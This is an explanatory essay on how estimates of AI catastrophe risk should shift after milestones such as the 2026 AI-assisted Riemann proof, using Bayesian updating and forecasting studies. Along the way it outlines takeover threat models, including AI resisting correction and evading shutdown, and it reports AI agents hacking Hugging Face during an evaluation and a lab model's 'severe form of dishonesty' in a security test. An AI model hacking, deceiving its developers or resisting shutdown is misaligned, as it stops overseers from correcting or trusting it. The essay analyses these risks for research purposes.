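# How AI risk arguments should update when predicted milestones pass without catastrophe

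## What is being tested and how evidence changes a probability

Many researchers hold that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, up to human extinction. This *risk claim* usually comes with forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities and what will happen once it does. A *milestone* is any ability or date named in such a forecast that people can check. A date may pass without the predicted ability, or the ability may arrive without the predicted harm. In either case, anyone who had already estimated the risk has to decide whether to change that estimate, in which direction and by how much. The tools for that decision come from probability theory and the philosophy of science.

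One milestone passed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records four machine checks by the following day, none of which found errors.

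The Riemann hypothesis featured in arguments about AI risk long before anyone could prove it. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a page last edited in 2020 on a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, describes an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis, turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The page tentatively credits the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had also named a proof of the hypothesis as a danger threshold, according to Snider (2026) in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. When the proof came, a mathematician posted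 a letter and some files, and no such catastrophe followed.

Within days people were drawing opposite lessons. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reaction of Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to any task with a definite test of success, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is too weak for a weapon but comes from a production line that may be able to enrich it further. He rejected the suspicion that AI had merely been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had singled out this one beforehand.

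Snider finds the same event reassuring. Snider agrees that the time left before very powerful AI is short, but sees no reason to raise the probability of catastrophe. Superhuman research ability came before a broad ability to act in the world, an order Snider considers lucky and unplanned. The "sharp left turn", a feared point where an AI's abilities generalise very far but its good behaviour does not, did not appear. Claude kept working on the problem, and did not steer Alpöge towards an easier one or break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider thinks an AI like that might do much of the research on AI safety. The commenter Random Developer replies that this helps only if a lasting solution exists, and suspects that none does. Williams raises a third possibility, that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a system able to prove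 the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky and Snider disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's lesson is mostly about how powerful AI is about to become, while Snider's is mostly about how AI behaves at a given level of power, so they could both be right. Whether the total risk goes up or down depends on how the two lessons combine, and working that out requires splitting the risk claim into its steps.

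### The chain from capability to catastrophe

The risk claim has four steps: AI becomes extremely powerful; its goals, or the goals of the people using it, are harmful; attempts to control it fail; and catastrophe follows. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes that the second step combines. In the first, harm comes from accidents or malicious users, such as a small group that gets expert help with a biological weapon, and the AI need not be more intelligent than people. In the second, the AI itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

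The argument for that second route has several steps. People cannot specify exactly what they want from a machine. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. AI that improves AI may quickly surpass human ability. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system, it resists, and by then its ability to resist exceeds their ability to correct it. Swoboda and colleagues discuss critics who stress the "checkpoints" at which humanity could still intervene, from declining to build such a system to switching it off. They answer that the checkpoints are weak once a superintelligence exists, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them.

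In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the whole chain to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might survive and describe four "survival stories", each of which breaks the chain at a particular point and faces its own main difficulty.

| Survival story | What happens | Where the chain breaks | Main difficulty |
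|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough | Premise one | Past progress, money and talent all point towards further gains |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans further development | Premise one | Developers are in a race that no single party can stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | Premise two | Humans and AI compete for resources and for control |
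| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Premise two | Small chances of failure add up over many systems and many years |

The alignment story asks for less than its name suggests. An AI that cares only about abstruse mathematics and leaves people alone would do.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. The probability of destruction is then the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. They conclude that nobody can dismiss the risk without great confidence in the survival stories. That seems right, but the result depends almost entirely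 on the probabilities assigned to the four layers.

The layers can be used to compare the two lessons from the Riemann proof. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts with an even chance for each layer, and the proof lowers their estimate of a technical plateau from 50% to 25%. The total rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If Claude's conduct also leads them to raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 70%, the total falls to about 5.6%, slightly below where it started. A smaller revision on alignment would have left the total higher than before. Yudkowsky and Snider could accept every fact about the event and still disagree about whether the total should rise or fall, because they disagree about the size of one revision.

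Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or a permanent loss of human autonomy, over a period of a few thousand years. In a footnote they add that readers can run the same argument for catastrophe, by which they mean the death of millions or more. The risk claim covers this milder outcome too. They define "extremely powerful" as powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, which makes premise two hard to test, because whenever a system does no harm, someone can say that it was not yet powerful enough. The Riemann proof tests premise two only for people who had said beforehand that a system able to find it would be dangerous.

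### Missed dates and quiet arrivals

A *missed date* is a milestone that fails because the capability had not arrived by the predicted date. A *quiet arrival* is a milestone where the capability arrived but the predicted harm did not follow. "The doomsayers were wrong again" can refer to either, which causes a good deal of confusion because the two outcomes bear on different links of the chain.

A missed date is evidence about timing. If someone forecast that AI would do the work of a research mathematician by 2020, the schedule was wrong, but the absence of such an AI in 2020 is almost no evidence about whether it would be dangerous. A long run of missed dates does start to count against premise one, since it is what we would expect to see if AI were approaching a technical plateau. How much it counts depends on the period the claim covers. Cappelen and colleagues consider two reasons to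 expect a plateau, that larger language models will not learn to plan and that developers will run out of human text to train on. They answer that both may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. A ten-year delay is therefore very weak evidence against a claim about the next few thousand years, but close to decisive against a claim that catastrophe would come by 2035.

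Milestones can also arrive earlier than forecast. Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as recently as July, and to about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, but warns that many forecasters there don't update their old predictions. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a short list of prize problems that includes Riemann, by the end of the year. An early arrival is evidence about timing just as a late one is, so anyone who would have worried less after a ten-year delay has reason to worry more when a milestone arrives ten years early.

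When a milestone passes without catastrophe, that is evidence about premise two, the step from capability to harm, but the lack of harm can have several causes. The system's goals may be harmless, or oversight may have worked. The capability may have been too narrow to do damage, as with an AI that can prove theorems but can't plan a practical project. Or the harm may not have happened yet. Snider's reading of the Riemann proof depends on the first explanation being correct.

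Cappelen and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which the wrong explanation for a city's survival would be fatal. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI that could destroy a small city. Since the city is still standing, nobody tries to halt development. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. An observer in 2030 who concluded that powerful AI is harmless would have attributed the city's survival to the AI's goals instead of the safety technology.

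### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

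Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that an old bridge has a serious hidden flaw. A heavy lorry then drives across. The crossing would leave fresh cracks 20% of the time if the bridge is flawed, and 5% of the time, from ordinary wear, if it is sound. No cracks appear. That result has a probability of 0.80 if the bridge is flawed and 0.95 if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The starting odds of a flaw were 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the new odds are 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21, which is a probability of a little over 17%. If cracks had appeared, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and the engineer's estimate would have risen to 50%.

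The quiet crossing is evidence that the bridge is sound, but only weak evidence, because a flawed bridge gets through most crossings too. People tend to consider only one of the two probabilities. Some conclude that the bridge is sound because it held, which ignores the 0.80 chance that a flawed bridge would hold, while others conclude that the crossing means nothing because a flawed bridge would probably have held as well, which ignores the 0.95 chance for a sound one.

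The example also contains a rule that Yudkowsky named "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay. Before the lorry crosses, the engineer can work out that cracks have an 8% chance of appearing (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05) and that a quiet crossing has a 92% chance. Weighting the two possible new estimates by these chances gives 0.92 × 17.4% + 0.08 × 50%, which comes to 20%, the estimate the engineer began with. This holds for any claim H and any observation E:

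P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The estimate before an observation is the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if an outcome would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. The less likely of the two results changes the estimate more.

The rule applies to everyone in the argument over the Riemann proof. If the proof raises Yudkowsky's estimate, then every earlier month without one should have lowered it, but only slightly, because almost nobody expected a proof in any given month. Sceptics who cited AI's weakness at deep mathematics as reassurance should raise their estimates now that the weakness is gone. If Claude's good conduct lowers Snider's estimate, bad conduct would have had to raise it, and Snider's list of things Claude might have done but didn't suggests that it would have.

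The weaker point in Snider's case is the likelihood ratio. Many of the people who worry most expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to gain from behaving badly. On their view, good conduct in 2026 was almost as probable if the risk claim is true as if it is false, so the ratio is close to 1. Mowshowitz makes a similar claim about survival so far in a section of his post headed "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". That may be correct, but someone still has to estimate how much reassurance "not much" is.

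### What a failed prediction refutes

The philosopher Karl Popper took an older and stricter approach in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), arguing that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how much starlight would bend near the sun, and astronomers at the 1919 eclipse could have measured a different amount. By the same standard, someone who believes the risk claim should be able to name an observation that would refute it.

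One obstacle to refuting the risk claim is that it states a probability. "A 20% chance of catastrophe" is compatible with both catastrophe and survival, and Popper recognised that statements of probability never strictly contradict a finite set of observations. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can still count for or against such a claim by degrees. Refutation in Popper's sense is the extreme case, in which an observation occurs that the claim gave probability zero, and the odds of the claim fall to zero.

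The other obstacle affects even claims that are not about chances. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, and in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general. To get a checkable prediction from a central claim, people have to add *auxiliary hypotheses*, which are further assumptions about the circumstances, the instruments or anything else the prediction needs. If the claim H and the auxiliaries A and B together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of H, A and B is false, but logic alone does not settle which.

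Astronomers encountered both possibilities in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity implied, they kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

The story in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to complete a proof depends on many assumptions. The AI must care only about the proof. The proof must need far more computing power than the AI already has, and the AI must be able to seize the rest without anyone stopping it. No catastrophe occurred in November 2026, so these assumptions were not all true of Claude. This is a modest result because the story was a thought experiment about how an innocent order could go wrong. It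 gave no date and did not imply that every AI proof would end that way. A worried reader can give up the assumption about computing power and keep everything else. A sceptic who once said that AI would never do original mathematics can similarly say that mathematics was never the kind of intelligence that matters.

Each of these is a *rescue*, a change to an auxiliary hypothesis that saves the central claim after a failed prediction. Some rescues are sound, as Neptune was, and some are *ad hoc*, with nothing in their favour except that they save the claim, and no new test to face. Telling them apart is one step of a longer procedure, which runs in this order:

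1. State in advance which outcomes would count against the risk claim.
2. Estimate the likelihood ratio of a quiet outcome and work out how far it moves the estimate.
3. Decide which premise a failed prediction counts against, and divide the blame in numbers.
4. Check any rescue for ad hocness. The test case is the "population bomb", a forecast of mass famine from 1968.
5. Move a missed date by a rule that was in place before the miss. Peak oil, the forecast of an imminent decline in oil production, gives the older example, and the scenario *AI 2027* the recent one.
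6. Ask whether precautions prevented the harm, as people still ask about Y2K, the computer date fault that threatened to cause failures in January 2000.
7. Allow for dangers that would give no warning before they struck.
8. Judge the forecaster's record separately from the claim.
9. Put the steps together on one real case, the hacking ability of AI systems in 2026.

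## Stating in advance what would count against the claim

Yudkowsky and Snider decided what the Riemann proof meant for the long-run risk after it had arrived. Three and a half years earlier, in spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, had put a similar question to 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Each estimated the chance that an AI system would be responsible, by 2030, for solving at least one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the risk of catastrophe if that happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers.

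The worried group's median chance of a solution was 10%, and the sceptics' was 20%. With a solution, the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would be 20%, against about 24% without one. The sceptics' would be 0.12%, against 0.10%. So both groups thought a solution unlikely, and neither expected one to make them much more worried. These were ten-minute forecasts and don't deserve much weight. But the participants made them before the event, so they could not fit them to the outcome, as someone writing a reaction in November 2026 could.

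### Writing a question that someone can settle

The claim that AI may destroy humanity this century specifies nothing that people could check before 2100. To test it sooner, a forecaster has to name an event that people could observe within a few years, set a deadline, choose a judge and estimate the event's probability. The forecaster then states what the long-run estimate will become if the event happens by the deadline and what it will become if it doesn't. A question that resolves soon and would change the long-run estimate is called a *crux*.

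Most worries need a lot of work before they take this form. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to collect warning signs, then wrote questions about them. One expert's sign was that an AI system in use would do something bad or deceptive, and a fault analysis would show it wasn't a mistake. The question had a deadline of 2030 and could resolve yes in three ways. An inquiry into an unintended action could report that an AI from one of the top three laboratories had, or might have, deceived its developers. A panel of experts could conclude that such an AI had hidden its plans while causing at least $10,000 of damage. Or a top laboratory could report that one of its own most advanced systems had behaved deceptively.

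For each draft question, the writers looked for cases where the answer would be yes although the feared event had not happened, or no although it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, because people learn little from a question whose answer they can already predict. Some gaps remained. Another of their questions resolves yes if AI systems block more than 10% of a country's people from some lawful part of the internet for three months. An ordinary automated web filter might meet that condition, but it would make few people more worried about extinction.

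If a prediction's terms are vague, each side can read the result its own way when the deadline comes. Both groups in the 2023 project cared whether AI systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their final goals, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Yet learning the answer to a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed the median member's view in either group. One participant complained that the answer depended so much on what counted, and on who was judging, that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

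Leaving out the date can hide a disagreement almost completely. The worried group gave a median chance of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, their final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Part of the difference arises because the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, but much of it comes from timing. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

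A test is also of little use if only one side trusts its judge. One proposed crux was whether anyone would find, by 2030, a solution in principle to alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that people can live with. A panel chosen by the worried group would decide. If the panel said yes, that group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues did better with a question about American regulation, where disputes would go to a panel with half its members recommended by each camp.

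It is easy to name an update for one answer and forget the other. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and says that she would then raise her estimate to 28%. By the conservation of expected evidence, those numbers also fix her estimate if no such AI appears:

estimate if no = (present estimate − chance of yes × estimate if yes) / chance of no

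Alice's estimate after a no is therefore (20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65, or 15.7%. If 2030 passes without such an AI and she still says 20%, despite no other relevant news, at least one of her earlier numbers was not what she believed. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use this example, asked participants only for the estimate after a yes and calculated the estimate after a no.

The same arithmetic can show that a forecaster's answers are inconsistent. For example, if a forecaster gives a crux a 20% chance and says the risk would be 10% if it happened, the total risk must be at least 2%, so it cannot be 1%. McCaslin and colleagues built this check into their survey and found that even skilled forecasters often struggled at first to give numbers that passed it.

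### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's 2023 project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on the evidence that would change each of their minds. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. Over eight weeks in April and May, participants read, argued on a forum and met opponents on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

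The outcome they forecast was narrower than the catastrophes in the risk claim. It covered extinction, or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year.

By the end of the debate, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even that slight convergence owed little to the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk in the months after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, because each side could state the other's main arguments in terms the other would have recognised.

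The two groups might still have expected different things in the next few years, in which case events might settle their disagreement even though argument had not. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on 37 of them, mostly in about ten minutes each. To rank these, the organisers needed a measure of how informative each answer would be.

### Value of information

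The *value of information* of a question is how much its answer would change an estimate on average, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. It is low if the question is about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that wouldn't change anyone's estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 25% and who finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The simplest score for the crux is the average size of the change, which is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points.

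Percentage points work badly for very small risks, though. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, and subtraction makes it look trivial beside a move from 15% to 18%. The institute therefore uses logarithms. If *p* is the present estimate, *c* the chance of a yes, *p*₁ the estimate after a yes and *p*₀ the estimate after a no, then:

value of information = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

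where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is the distance between a new estimate *q* and the old one. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they separate. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0536 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%. The crux is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

That number means little until we compare it with the value of the best possible question, whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, that question has a value of 0.244. The crux in the example has about 5% of that value.

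The organisers built the example to match a typical result. The median score for a participant's own best crux was 5.3% of the maximum among the worried and 9.5% among the sceptics. Those figures probably overstate how useful the questions are, because each participant's best score is the highest of more than thirty rough guesses and so is partly luck. No single question resolving by 2030 had a median score above 2.5% among the worried or 1.2% among the sceptics.

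The question that scored highest with each group was about other people's opinions. For the worried, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their own estimates had halved. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. Deferring to people you trust is reasonable, but those people will need evidence too. Some indicators that commentators often discuss scored zero with the median member of both groups, including American growth above 4% a year and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release.

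### The crux both sides shared

The question that did the most to bring the two sides' views closer together was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, "or a similar project" would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective plans to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Including similar projects was a sensible precaution, since ARC Evals had changed its name before the results came out.

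Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect with a pair whose disagreement was typical. The worried participant started at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The worried participant would rise to 30.5% after a yes and fall to 19.4% after a no, while the sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap would therefore widen to about 30 points after a yes and narrow to about 19 after a no. Both thought a no more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by roughly one point, or about 5%.

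Most of that convergence comes from the worried participant becoming less worried if nothing happens. Sceptics often ask for this kind of commitment, in which a worried person says in advance how much their estimate would fall if a specific event did not happen by a specific date. In this case, the estimate would fall by only a small amount.

The wording is still imprecise. An AI might evade deactivation by keeping spare copies of itself on several commercial cloud services, or by the much harder route of breaking into secured computing clusters and running there. The worried participants also did not all agree on which way a yes should change their level of concern. Some thought it would be mildly reassuring, because it would show that testers could catch such abilities in time.

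### Looking for better questions

The best shared crux closes only 5% of the gap, perhaps because the participants picked poor questions. *Conditional Trees* tested a more systematic way of finding good ones. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that would change that estimate. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the risk, rated a selection of them, along with popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms.

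The interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' popular questions with similar deadlines, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.025). For questions with later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but with so few people, that could have been chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users mostly choose questions about events that interest them, not because the answers bear on extinction.

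Even with the ninefold difference, the average near-term question from the interviews was worth only 1.2% of the maximum. The highest score among them, 3.55%, went to a question about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or homes. That score depended heavily on one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought the event more likely and would have changed their estimates much less.

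A separate group of eleven worried experts rated some of the same questions. Both groups valued questions about concrete harm, but the question of whether there would still be no aligned, highly capable AI by 2070 was worth 14.7% of the maximum to the experts and 0.4% to the superforecasters. The superforecasters cared much more about whether specialists would come to think an extinction-level pathogen was feasible and cheap.

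McCaslin and colleagues suggest one reason is that sceptics tend to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that engineers will probably solve when they need to, so they learn little from news about it. The 2023 debates suggest two more. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, so lethal technology would be informative to them, and they gave little weight to long theoretical arguments until real-world evidence supported them. The worried group was more willing to trust such arguments, so evidence about whether AI systems have the wrong goals mattered more to it.

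The same outcome could move the two groups in opposite directions. If no aligned AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried, presumably because they pictured powerful systems that nobody had managed to align. The superforecasters would become less worried, perhaps because they took it as a sign that no such powerful system existed. Only four to six experts answered each question, so some of these differences may be noise. Every expert in the survey was worried and every superforecaster was sceptical, so the effect of expertise also cannot be separated from the effect of being worried.

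### What had happened by late 2026

Most of these questions run until 2030, but several have already resolved or nearly resolved. The table gives the 2023 answers to five questions from the adversarial collaboration. Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row need not average out as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes / if no | State in late 2026 |
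|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Close |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | Close |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Partly met |
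| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | No such finding |

The Riemann proof meets the wording of the first question, which required only that prompting an AI had produced the key pieces of a solution. It is also relevant to the coding question, because millions of lines written by Claude passed a computer check, although a mathematical proof is not ordinary software. On forecasting, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied.

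The fourth question shows the problem with loose wording. Its list of power-seeking acts includes hacking on an AI's own initiative. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, as METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). A yes also requires the developer to try to "disable or destroy" the system. It is unclear whether stopping the agents' run would be enough, or whether OpenAI would have to withdraw the model. A clear answer would matter most on this question, because the worried group's two estimates are further apart here than on the other four in the table.

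METR had not reached the conclusion in the fifth question. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low, and gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason. The deadline for the worried group's promised reduction is still four years away.

At least one of the events that *Conditional Trees* asked about has also happened. The condition was that a top laboratory report deceptive behaviour by its own system, and in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic described its model's conduct in a British government security test as "a severe form of dishonesty". The experts had given the event a 66% chance and would on average have multiplied their risk estimates by only 1.1 if it happened. The superforecasters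 had given it a 32% chance and would on average have multiplied theirs by 3.2. A few people may have raised the superforecasters' average a lot, since the middle half of their answers across all the near-term interview questions ranged from no change to multiplying by 1.5.

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its early waves the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. This happened with the Riemann proof, fourteen years before the deadline. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Models had reached 94% on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd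 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

LEAP adds frequent, dated forecasts from a large panel, with written reasons. Its first three waves included no questions about how each answer would change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, since the institute does most of its work on risk in separate projects. The forecasts can therefore show that many experts expected slower progress in mathematics, but not what those experts should now think about the danger. It is a separate issue whether forecasters who are accurate on such questions should be trusted about 2100.

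LEAP also had a problem with wording. One question asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the expected share of the panel is different from the chance of rapid progress. Someone who is nearly certain that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 20%, and so would someone who thinks a fifth is just the most likely share. The institute corrected its report. Wording had a larger effect in a survey the institute published in 2023, where the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of other rare events. An effect of that size makes a planned update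 from 25% to 23% hard to measure.

### Why single milestones move estimates so little

Most people in these studies expected most near-term milestones to change their long-run estimates only slightly. One reason is that someone forecasting to 2100 still has to account for the seventy years after 2030, and seven quiet years are weak evidence about what will happen in those later decades.

Arithmetic also makes large upward updates improbable for the sceptics. A person at 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the group put the chance of those disasters at about one in 400. Better cruxes may also exist that neither study found.

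Milestones still matter, because small updates add up. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of their superforecasters about every combination of four high-scoring questions. Two were discussed above, on AI systems shutting people out of accounts and elections and on extinction-level pathogens. The others were whether developers would have to shut down an AI that sought power, and whether AI would cause a million unintended deaths and meet an ineffective response. The group's average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%. That estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened. If none happened by its deadline, the last of which is in 2050, the estimate would fall to about 0.3 times its starting level, even though the same forecasters would barely react to one such deadline passing.

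## Working out how far a quiet outcome should move the estimate

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, December 2024), Scott Alexander argued against concluding that a danger is imaginary because many warnings about it came to nothing. People usually warn of a danger before it causes harm, so nothing happens after most of their warnings.

He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that 250 mg might kill, not that it would.

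The patient should still have learned something from the three safe doses, and Alexander uses an example from the war in Ukraine to show how to calculate how much. Some people feared that Russia would respond to new Western weapons with a nuclear strike. Suppose the chance of a strike is 2% for each new type of weapon under one theory and zero under a rival theory. Someone gives the theories even odds, then sees three new types of weapon arrive without a strike. The probability of three quiet outcomes is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.941, under the first theory and 1 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.941. The probability of the first theory therefore falls from 50% to 0.941 / 1.941, or 48.5%.

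A quiet outcome counts much more heavily against a forecaster who gave a high probability. Alexander imagines "Penny Panic", who says before every American election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship if they win. Suppose Penny puts the chance at 90% per term, you put it at almost zero, and you think you are both equally likely to be right. Your estimate for the next term is the average, 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the probability that Penny is right has fallen from 50% to about 0.1%. Your estimate for the next term is now 0.1% × 90%, or 0.09%.

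Both results come from one formula. If a claim gives harm a chance *q* at every step, and the rival claim gives it no chance, then:

odds after *n* quiet steps = old odds × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table shows the probability of the claim after different numbers of quiet steps, starting from 50%.

| Claimed chance of harm at each step | After 1 quiet step | After 3 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
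| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% | 35.3% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 42.2% | 25.9% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

"They have been wrong three times" is a very strong objection to someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% each time, but a very weak one to someone who put it at 2%. Many people give no number when they issue warnings, so critics can assume they meant 90% and supporters can assume 2%.

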